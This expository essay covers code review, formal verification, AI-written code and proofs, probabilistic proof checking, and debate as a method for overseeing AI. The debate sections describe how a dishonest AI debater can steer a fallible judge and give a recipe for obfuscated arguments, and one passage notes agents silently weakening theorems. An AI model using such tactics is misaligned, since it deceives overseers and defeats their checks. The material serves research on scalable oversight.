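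The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which has more than 4,400 signatories, includes both certainty and understanding among the values of mathematics. It allows extremely long or difficult arguments, provided that people can in principle understand them without secret knowledge or special equipment. It also suggests that mathematical organizations might require people to describe the central arguments that automated tools produce. Alpöge's proof could be checked independently from the first day, but its only such description was a four-page note. Such a requirement would have delayed the proof's journal publication without giving anyone a reason to doubt the theorem.

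*Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) proposes a stricter rule that every proof must have a version that is simple enough for each person or program checking it and close enough in meaning to the original. Yu and Jia admit that there is no agreed way to measure how much meaning a summary loses. They also suggest that proofs by AI systems may be hard to shorten, which turned out to be wrong for the Riemann hypothesis.

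Some theorems may have no better explanation than a long computation. In 2016, three computer scientists settled whether the positive whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². They showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. The computer's proof took up about 200 terabytes. People can describe how the program divided the problem into cases, but there may be no better explanation of why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

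## Reviewing and verifying large programs

Unlike a finished proof, which can stay the same forever, a working program changes almost every day, and developers rarely reread all of it to check a change. In code review, a developer sends colleagues a diff, a list of the lines to add and remove. One or more reviewers comment on it, the developer revises it, and somebody merges it into the shared version. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports that the median change at Google affected 24 lines and that most changes had a single reviewer.

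A diff is quick to read because it leaves out most of the program. Suppose a developer changes a function to return a distance in metres instead of feet. The one-line diff looks fine, but it doesn't show the forty other parts of the program that still expect feet. A mathematician can replace a lemma's proof without affecting the theorems that use the lemma, because those theorems depend only on its statement. Most functions have no comparable statement, so a reviewer has to guess what the rest of the program relies on.

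A reader also can't see a program's state, meaning the values it holds in memory at a given moment. Here is a routine for withdrawing money from an account:

1. Read the balance.
2. If the balance is smaller than the withdrawal, stop.
3. Subtract the withdrawal from the balance and store the result.

The routine works if only one copy runs at a time. But if the balance is 100 and two people who share the account each withdraw 80 at the same moment, both copies can read 100 before either stores a result, and both withdrawals succeed. To notice this, a reviewer has to think about the order in which the steps of the two copies run, and the steps of two copies of a ten-step routine can run in 184,756 orders.

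Mathematicians often read proofs to learn methods they can use. Developers usually gain less from reading each other's code, and employers mostly reward them for writing it. In December 2011, one reviewer approved a change to OpenSSL, free software that many websites use for encryption. The change lacked a check on the length of a message, so attackers could read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The code was public, but nobody reported the flaw, later named Heartbleed, until 2014.

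### What reviewers find

Michael Fagan of IBM described a much stricter kind of review in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). About four people studied the code in advance and then went through it together, led by a trained moderator. They recorded errors but did not stop to fix them. Fagan recommended covering about 150 statements an hour, in meetings of at most two hours. At that pace, a team of four spends about 27 person-hours in meetings for every thousand statements. On a program of roughly 4,400 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of the errors discovered during development, a figure that excludes any errors everyone missed.

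The best-known data on reading speed come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed 3.2 million lines of code in about 2,500 reviews over ten months. SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, published the results in 2006. It recommended reviewing fewer than 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400, because reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes. When they read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. SmartBear also advised reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

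The Cisco developers used SmartBear's own product, and nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Large changes may also include more repetitive code with fewer defects to find, so speed and size may not explain the whole difference. But the advice fits what psychologists have found about attention. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 50 working years to read the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines.

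To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need code with known faults. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 freelance developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes, some of them planted. Nobody found all seven. The average reviewer found about a third, close to the share of planted errors that medical journal reviewers caught. More experienced developers did not reliably do better.

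Studies of real projects have also found limits to code review. A research paper republished by HackerNoon summarizes work on Chromium and Node.js packages, where reviewers were not very effective overall at finding security flaws, though they could spot some kinds, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in visitors' browsers. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and found 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650. Reviewers do catch such flaws, but that figure doesn't measure how many they miss.

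Reviewers miss security flaws partly because they are looking for something else. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on. In an online experiment with 146 participants, most of them developers, some people who had missed a vulnerability found it after being told it was there. Many still couldn't find it unless the code suggested a familiar kind of attack. Reminders therefore help reviewers who know what to look for, but others would need to learn more about attacks.

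Reviewers also do more than look for faults. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found in 2013 that only about one in seven code review comments at Microsoft concerned a defect. Suggestions for making the code cleaner or easier to read were more common.

### A back door that isn't in the source code

Reviewers read source code, but a computer runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Ken Thompson's doctored compiler exploits this difference. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how an attacker could make one:

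1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could notice this. The attacker therefore makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it adds both changes to the result.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source code once and installs the resulting compiler.
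4. The attacker restores the original source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the back door to the login program. If someone uses the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source code, it puts both changes into the new compiler.

David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect this, called diverse double-compiling. Someone compiles the suspect compiler's clean source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If neither compiler has a back door, and each always translates the same code in the same way, the final file should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from that source code. If the files differ, someone needs to find out why. The method fails only if both compilers contain the same back door, which is less likely if different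 people wrote them.

### Reviewing code written by AI

AI systems write code much faster than people can review it. De Moura (2026, *Lean*) reported that they wrote more than 30% of new code at Google and 25% to 30% at Microsoft, and that Meta was aiming for 50%. These figures are second-hand and already look low. He also cited tests by the security company Veracode, in which 45% of code from more than 100 models failed basic security checks, and a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that he now accepts every change without reading the diff.

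Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work, studied more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). It reported these differences for teams that used AI heavily:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Changes merged | 98% more |
| Average size of a change | 154% larger |
| Review time | 91% longer |
| Bugs per developer | 9% more |

About twice as many changes, each about two and a half times as large, would give reviewers roughly five times as much code to read. The small rise in bugs could mean that AI-written code has fewer bugs per line, or that people have not yet found many of the bugs. The comparison can't show that AI caused the differences, because teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways.

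In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, compared 470 changes to open-source projects. It reported an average of about 10.8 problems per change written with AI and 6.5 per change written by people alone. CodeRabbit counted the problems with its own tool, so the figures depend on what that tool detects.

A change can pass every test and still be unacceptable, for example because it duplicates existing code or makes the program harder to maintain. The evaluator METR asked four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) to judge changes that AI agents from 2024 and 2025 had written for three open-source projects. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

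In October 2026, the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, a test that grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two results don't show whether models improved. But even the best model produced many changes that a maintainer would have to read and then reject.

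AI systems can also review code, including old code that few people still read. In January 2026, the developers of OpenSSL fixed twelve security flaws, and the security company AISLE said its AI system had found all of them. Some had been in the code for more than 20 years, although many people had examined OpenSSL after Heartbleed.

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* reports that security researchers had found the flaws during audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher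 had set up, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass attacks. Attackers can use the same models to look for flaws, so AI audits make websites safer only if developers fix the flaws and site owners install the fixes before attackers find the flaws.

### The dispute over proving programs correct

Reviews and tests leave some faults behind, which is why people try to prove programs correct. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that this was bound to fail. They thought mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of discussing, refereeing, restating and reusing it. In their view, proofs of programs would never go through this process, because they are long and shallow and nobody wants to read them. They imagined a programmer feeding a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and getting back a 20,000-line proof.

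They also had objections that would apply even if people enjoyed reading such proofs:

- No proof can cover the step from people's informal wishes to a specification.
- Comparing a program with a specification is useful only if people wrote the two independently. In practice, when the two disagree, developers change one of them using what they know about the other.
- Real specifications are long and messy. The payroll of the French national railways, for instance, needed more than 3,000 pay rates.
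- Programs change constantly, and a proof about one version might not apply to another that differs by a single line.

De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never accept a real program, because every large program contains mistakes. Using the *Titanic* as a comparison, they also warned that people who came to trust a verifier might remove safeguards that no longer seemed necessary, which would make any failure much worse.

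In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, Edsger Dijkstra had already replied to a 1977 version of the paper. He accused the paper of describing program proofs as long, ugly and boring and then concluding that nobody would discuss them, when researchers were already discussing them enthusiastically. He found it absurd to suggest that a line of program needs 66 lines of proof. In his view, a good formal argument is the most concise way to capture an idea and convince someone else.

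Looking back on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Leslie Lamport thought that the paper by De Millo and colleagues made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions. In his view, it contrasted sensible engineering that ignored verification with unrealistic verification that only naive enthusiasts supported. The letter itself complained that the journal published algorithms without requiring any argument that they worked, and jokingly suggested that De Millo and colleagues had persuaded it to do so.

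A reply by W. D. Maurer, also from 1979, has held up best. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) quotes his argument that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, because people trust the compiler. He hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. Dijkstra wanted proofs of programs to be good enough to read, but Maurer thought people wouldn't need to read them, which is true of most large program proofs today. The social process now concerns the proof assistants, shared libraries and specifications, which many people read and use.

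Maurer also accepted that a formal proof is not enough without an informal judgment that the specification describes what people want. The problem De Millo and colleagues raised about specifications therefore remains, but it is no reason to give up formal proof.

People still disagree about the paper. Lipton (2019) recalls in *a polemical overreach* that when Harry Lewis of Harvard was editing a collection of classic computer science papers, a colleague told him to leave this one out because of its "polemical overreach". Tony Hoare, who helped found the field of program proofs, wrote in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the problems this research was meant to solve.

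### Proofs about models of machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification*. He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but no theorem can guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a computer, because that is a physical process. He concluded that program verification could not be completely reliable, even in theory.

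In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) replied that the same is true of physics. Newton proved theorems about a mathematical model of the planets, and engineers use such theorems successfully even though no model is guaranteed to match the world. Paulson thought Fetzer's argument worked only against someone who wanted verification to replace testing.

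The developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, still test it. A kernel is the central part of an operating system, which controls memory and decides which program runs. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they test the assumptions behind the proof, versions the proof does not cover, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to see whether it does what people intended.

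Testing cannot replace the proof, though. Paulson compared software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

### What it cost to verify real programs

In 1979, De Millo and colleagues could point out that nobody had verified a working system. People have since verified several:

| Program | Code | Specifications and proofs | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
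| CompCert, a compiler for the C language | Included in the next column | 42,000 lines at first, about 100,000 by 2018 | 3 person-years at first, 6 by 2018 |
| seL4, an operating system kernel (2009) | 7,500 lines | 200,000 lines | About 25 person-years, including design |
| Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine (2026) | Not reported | About 330,000 lines | Not reported |
| xv6, a teaching operating system (2026) | 6,657 lines | About 1.6 million lines | 102 days, with AI agents |

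The seL4 proof has about 27 lines for each line of code. The xv6 proof has about 240, far more than the 66 that Dijkstra considered a caricature. De Millo and colleagues were right that such proofs can be enormous, but wrong that their size would make them useless.

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that the seL4 team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through early testing and student projects and the other 144 during verification. Slides by the Australian research organisation NICTA (2009) list about 150 more faults in the design and about 150 in the specification. When the program and specification disagreed, someone had to decide which was wrong, and often it was the specification. Writing a proof is therefore a good test of a specification, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the specification and the program share.

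Writing the first C version of seL4 took two weeks, followed by two months of testing and debugging. Verification took about 12 person-years, plus 10 for building general tools. NICTA estimated that verifying another similar kernel would take 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 for engineering the same kernel traditionally, without a proof. The developers have kept the proof up to date as they added features, so changing a program evidently does not require redoing its whole proof. By 2015 the proof files had grown to about 500,000 lines.

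The C compiler CompCert provides the best independent evidence that verification works. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes the proof that the machine code CompCert produces behaves as the source program specifies. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. In CompCert, they found faults only in parts that the proof did not cover.

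Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine separates the virtual machines of customers who share a computer. Mulligan reports in *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025) that Amazon's engineers planned for verification from the start and wrote the program in a restricted part of Rust. They proved that one customer's virtual machine cannot read or alter another's private data. When Chong, Dockins and colleagues described the project in 2026, the proof did not yet cover some functions, such as managing certain hardware devices. Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof assumes the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly.

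Much of the Nitro proof consists of specifications of the processor, the Rust code and the security properties, according to *Isabelle/HOL*. Judging whether these specifications are right is much more work than reading the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

All of these programs are small by commercial standards. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* cites a survey of 32 verified systems in real use. The largest had at most hundreds of thousands of lines, and the work took expert teams several person-years. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a proof for the whole Linux kernel would be about a billion lines long.

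### When AI agents write the proof

In 2026, AI agents greatly reduced the labour needed to write such proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a proof of about 7,800 lines in four days that February. The person guiding it gave hints when it got stuck but wrote none of the proof. The same person had once spent several months on a comparable proof about one part of a compiler. De Moura reports that ten agents designed a small programming language over a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it, in about 7,400 lines of Lean.

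*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes using AI to verify cryptographic code. An AI prover completed two theorems about limits on a function's result, but people still had to do some of the difficult parts. They chose the specifications and found the loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a program repeats a block of code. For example, if a loop adds the numbers from 1 to n, the invariant is that the total equals k(k+1)/2 after k rounds. Klaus and colleagues expected AI to take over more of this work.

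By October, agents were writing some of the specifications too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. They designed the overall approach and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. The agents helped write the intermediate specifications and the proof. The researchers were heavily involved in the specifications, but they did not have to inspect the proof because Rocq checked it.

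Their main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This holds for every order in which the processor's eight cores might run their steps, and even if the power fails and returns. To prove it, they had to show that no part of the kernel had a fault like the one in the withdrawal routine. They found 11 bugs, some of which could crash the system, even though xv6 is short and many students have read it.

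The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled system, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not need to trust the compiler. If a compiler like Thompson's had added a back door that let the system violate the theorem, the proof would have failed. They still have to trust Rocq and their mathematical model of the computer. While writing the proof, they found a bug in the official description of the processor, so Fetzer was right to worry that a model might not match the machine.

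The theorem also allows some bad behaviour. It restricts which outputs can appear but doesn't guarantee that any will, so a system that froze immediately would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it prints something. They have not proved that every program eventually gets to run, or that one program can't obtain another's secret data.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that AI agents may also weaken a theorem without saying so, so people still need to read the main specification. Many parts of a program have no specification to read. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up more than half of the code in real systems, and no theorem establishes when an error message is helpful.

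## Checking an answer without reading all of it

Someone who can't read a whole proof could read a random sample of its lines, but a sample will usually miss a single mistake. If one line in 17 million is wrong, a person who reads 10,000 random lines has about a 0.06% chance of reading it, and would have to read half the proof for an even chance. If 1% of the lines were wrong, a random sample of 459 lines would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

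Sampling would therefore work much better if one mistake in the original always caused many mistakes in whatever the reader samples. Computer scientists have found several ways to arrange this. In each, a weak verifier asks a strong but untrusted prover random questions.

### Freivalds's test

One of the simplest is a test for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry in the product of A and B combines a row of A with a column of B. Suppose a prover claims that A times B is C:

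```
A = [1 2]    B = [5 6]    C = [19 22]
    [3 4]        [7 8]        [43 51]
```

The first entry is right, because 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, but the last should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. To check C without recalculating its entries, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result. If C is the true product, multiplying C by r must give the same answer.

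| r | B times r | A times that | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Mismatch |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Mismatch |

Half of the possible choices of r expose the error, and at least half do so for matrices of any size. If the entry in row i and column j of C is wrong, switching the j-th number in r from 0 to 1 while keeping the others fixed changes the difference between the two answers in row i by the size of the error. The difference therefore can't be zero both times. Each round exposes a false product with probability at least one half, so the chance of missing it after 20 rounds is at most one in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.

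Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while checking the product with 20 rounds of the test takes 60 million. Recalculating 20 random entries of the product would take even fewer multiplications, but if only one entry were wrong, this would find it only 0.002% of the time.

The one-in-a-million figure depends only on the verifier's random choices. It holds whatever matrix the prover picks, as long as the prover doesn't know r in advance. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column.

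Mathematicians rarely accept such tests as proofs. In *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* (2019), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observed that people used probabilistic and interactive proofs in cryptography but not in mathematical research. He recalled an old joke that an algorithm with an error probability of 10<sup>−200</sup> is good enough for air traffic control but not for a mathematics journal. One reader suggested accepting a probabilistic proof if it is less likely to be wrong than a refereed one. Aaronson replied that a faulty source of random numbers would be a far more likely cause of error than the algorithm's 10<sup>−200</sup> chance of failure. Another reader, Daniel Gottesman, described an exception in which two of his colleagues had used random sampling to work out how much noise certain designs for quantum computers can tolerate, because there were too many cases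 to count.

### The sum-check protocol

In an interactive proof, the verifier and the prover exchange several messages, and the verifier can use random numbers to choose its questions. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced an important example in 1990, the sum-check protocol, with which a verifier can confirm the total of a huge number of values. Here is a tiny case. Let

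g(x, y) = x² + 3xy + 2y,

and suppose the prover claims that the values of g add up to 9 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1. This is true, since the values are 0, 2, 1 and 6. Both sides calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, and sends the result: s(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 2x² + 3x + 2.
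2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 7 = 9. It then picks a random x, say 5, and calculates s(5) = 67. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 67.
3. The prover sends t(y) = g(5, y) = 17y + 25.
4. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 25 + 42 = 67. It picks a random y, say 10, and calculates t(10) = 195, which is 94 modulo 101.
5. The verifier calculates g(5, 10) for itself, also gets 94, and accepts.

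Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 10. The true s(x) would fail step 2, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 2x² + 4x + 2. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so a random x will almost always leave the prover with another false claim. At x = 5, the false polynomial gives 72 instead of 67. The prover then needs a false t(y) too, such as 22y + 25. At y = 10, this gives 43, but the verifier's own calculation gives 94. A cheating prover has at most a 3 in 101 chance of succeeding here, and using a large prime instead of 101 makes that chance negligible.

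If g has 50 variables, the sum has about 10<sup>15</sup> terms, but the verifier needs only 50 rounds and calculates g just once. Such sums can also answer questions of logic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x, so every logical formula becomes a polynomial, and the sum counts the ways to make the formula true. So the prover can show that a formula has no solution without the verifier having to try any of the possibilities.

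Soon afterwards, Adi Shamir extended these ideas to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier in this way. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a game like Go with a limit on the number of moves. A verifier that could never work out the answer itself can therefore check it with an arbitrarily small probability of error.

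### Checking a proof by reading three bits

The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, proved in the early 1990s, lets a verifier check a solution without a conversation. As *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarizes it, if a program can check solutions to a problem in polynomial time, any solution can be re-encoded so that a verifier can test it by reading only three randomly chosen bits.

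One such test proves little. A correct proof passes every possible test, but if the claim is false, at least a fixed share of the tests will fail no matter what the prover writes, and this share doesn't shrink as proofs get longer. If it were 10%, for example, 44 tests would have a 99% chance of exposing a false claim, and the verifier would read at most 132 bits.

The re-encoding works because of the fact about polynomials that the sum-check protocol also uses. Suppose that part of a proof consists of the numbers 2, 5 and 10. Exactly one polynomial of degree 2 or less takes these values at 0, 1 and 2, namely x² + 2x + 2. The prover writes down its values at all the points from 0 to 100, again modulo 101. If the second number had been 6 instead of 5, the polynomial would have been 4x + 2:

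| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 26 | 37 | … |
| One number changed | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | … |

The two lists agree only at 0 and 2, so changing one number out of three has changed 99 out of 101. The rules of logic become equations between polynomials. If a single step breaks a rule, the two sides of an equation are different polynomials, which differ at almost every point. A prover could also write a list that doesn't come from any polynomial, so the verifier needs random tests to catch such lists too.

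### Short certificates for long proofs

A re-encoded proof is even longer than the original, so sending it to the verifier would be impractical. In 1992 Joe Kilian avoided this by using hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The prover sends only the fingerprint of the re-encoded proof, the verifier asks for a few random positions, and the prover sends the bits there, with some extra data to show that they match the fingerprint. Silvio Micali then used the hash function itself to choose the positions, so the prover can produce a short certificate that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Such certificates, called SNARGs or SNARKs, are already in wide use (Chen, Kalai and Xi, *How to Avoid Debate*, 2026). They are secure only against provers with limited computing power, because a prover who could find two proofs with the same fingerprint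 could cheat.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, produced certificates showing that a Lean checker had accepted a proof. They ran the independent checker nanoda inside a virtual machine that creates cryptographic evidence of its own calculations. For three very simple theorems, such as n + m = m + n, each certificate was about 4 kilobytes, took 15 to 19 minutes to make, and took less than 0.3 seconds to check. Lean could check the same theorems directly in less than 0.003 seconds, so for now the certificates save no time.

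A certificate could save a lot of time for a very long proof, because it stays the same size however long the proof is. But somebody has to produce it first. Producing the evidence for n + m = m + n took two minutes, even without the step that shrinks the certificate. That is about 46,000 times as long as checking the theorem directly. At that rate, producing the evidence for a proof that takes half an hour to check would take more than two years. The ratio may be lower for longer proofs, and many computers could share the work.

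A certificate can also show that a theorem has a Lean proof without revealing any of the proof. But it shows only that a particular program accepted its input. If that version of nanoda has a soundness bug, a false theorem can have a valid certificate. In 2026, Google published a certificate of this kind to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption. Wang and colleagues recount that the security company Trail of Bits found bugs in the program behind the certificate and used them to make a valid certificate for an even faster algorithm, which Trail of Bits did not have.

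### Questions that only people can answer

All these methods need a precise definition of a correct answer. For much of the work people want from AI systems, such as a legal contract or a review of medical research, only a person can judge whether the answer is good. Computer scientists model this judgment as a black box that they can query but can't look inside.

IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem can both fail for calculations that use a black box, such as a person's judgment. In the sum-check protocol, for example, the verifier has to calculate the polynomial g at points such as x = 5, although only 0 and 1 stand for real questions. A person can say whether a clause in a contract is fair, but has no answer to give for x = 5. Without the extra points, the protocol can't make one wrong answer affect many points, where a random check would probably find it. If the conclusion depends on a million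 human answers all being right, one prover has no general way to convince a verifier who asks only a few of the questions.

### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second prover. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which made the most useful true statements, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

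Irving and colleagues illustrated this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to the false total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and so on. After 20 rounds only one number is left. Besides some addition, the judge only has to check whether that number is prime, which is easy.

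In theory, such debates can settle every question in PSPACE with a judge that runs in polynomial time. Interactive proofs with one prover can do this too, but debate still works when the judge is a black box. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing power that takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the last question.

The second assumption is very demanding. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13). Alice can claim that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many, and in every round put the extra one in the half that contains 91. All of her other counts are correct, so Bob has to challenge that half every time, and the debate ends at 91, which the judge accepts as prime. A dishonest debater can steer the debate towards the judge's one mistake, so the judge can reach the wrong verdict despite being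 right about every other number below a million.

Irving and colleagues were also unsure whether people could reliably judge debates about subjects they don't understand. They imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and the debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference containing words the judge has never seen. The judge might still see that the inference follows logically. Alice can't then object to a different lemma, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

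The judge doesn't have to read much, though. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits a judge needs to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's message, the result of that step and the two values it depends on. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 of which give the location of the step Bob chose. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

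### Obfuscated arguments

Real AI systems have limited computing power, so Bob may know that Alice is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this had happened in debates between people about physics problems. They called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that tests show is not prime, although nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Neither debater knows where the factors are. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false, but could only say which by learning something about the factors. If the debaters keep splitting the ranges, the judge will almost certainly end up with a small range that really contains no factor.

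Honest arguments can look the same to a judge as dishonest ones. The honest debater could present a long, correct proof that the test for primes works, and the dishonest one could reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees that one side trusts it, the other doesn't, and a step seems fine. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to recognize this particular trick, but they couldn't distinguish honest from dishonest arguments as easily in the physics debates.

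They also gave a recipe for producing such arguments:

1. Choose a claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports your answer.
3. Repeat this for the new claim.

If your answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is about one in a thousand. So the argument almost certainly contains a false claim, but neither you nor your opponent knows which one it is.

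Judges would have to be extremely accurate to settle such debates. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unrealistic.

They concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be short, or robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are. Reading a random sample works in the same cases. A formal proof with millions of steps is neither short nor robust, but a proof assistant's kernel can check every step. The problem is therefore worst for long arguments in which every step matters and only a person can judge the steps.

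### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced a protocol called doubly-efficient debate in 2023. One debater, Alice, writes out every step in advance. The other, Bob, then points to a step that a person would reject, and the judge checks only that step. Both debaters can do this in polynomial time, and an honest debater wins even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. If human answers are always consistent, the judge has to give only one answer.

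The protocol requires that Alice be able to write a complete argument that people could check step by step. The debaters must also be able to predict the human verdict on every step, because otherwise Bob won't know which step to challenge.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version in which Alice predicts probabilities. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and Alice predicts that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in one study. If Bob objects, enough people examine the study to tell whether her prediction was about right.

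This version also requires that if no human answer's probability changes by more than 1 percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by at most K points. The number of human answers needed grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, the paper's formula gives on the order of 10 million answers about the one disputed step, so a practical version would need a formula that gives far fewer. The researchers also formalized the theorem in Lean with slightly different constants, and advised readers in doubt to trust those.

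### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Alice can't always write out the whole argument, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that the debaters expand one part at a time. Alice divides a claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true, so he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge, and Alice earns rewards for being right about Bob's errors.

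Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't reliably point to a bad estimate, so she gains almost nothing from the obfuscated argument.

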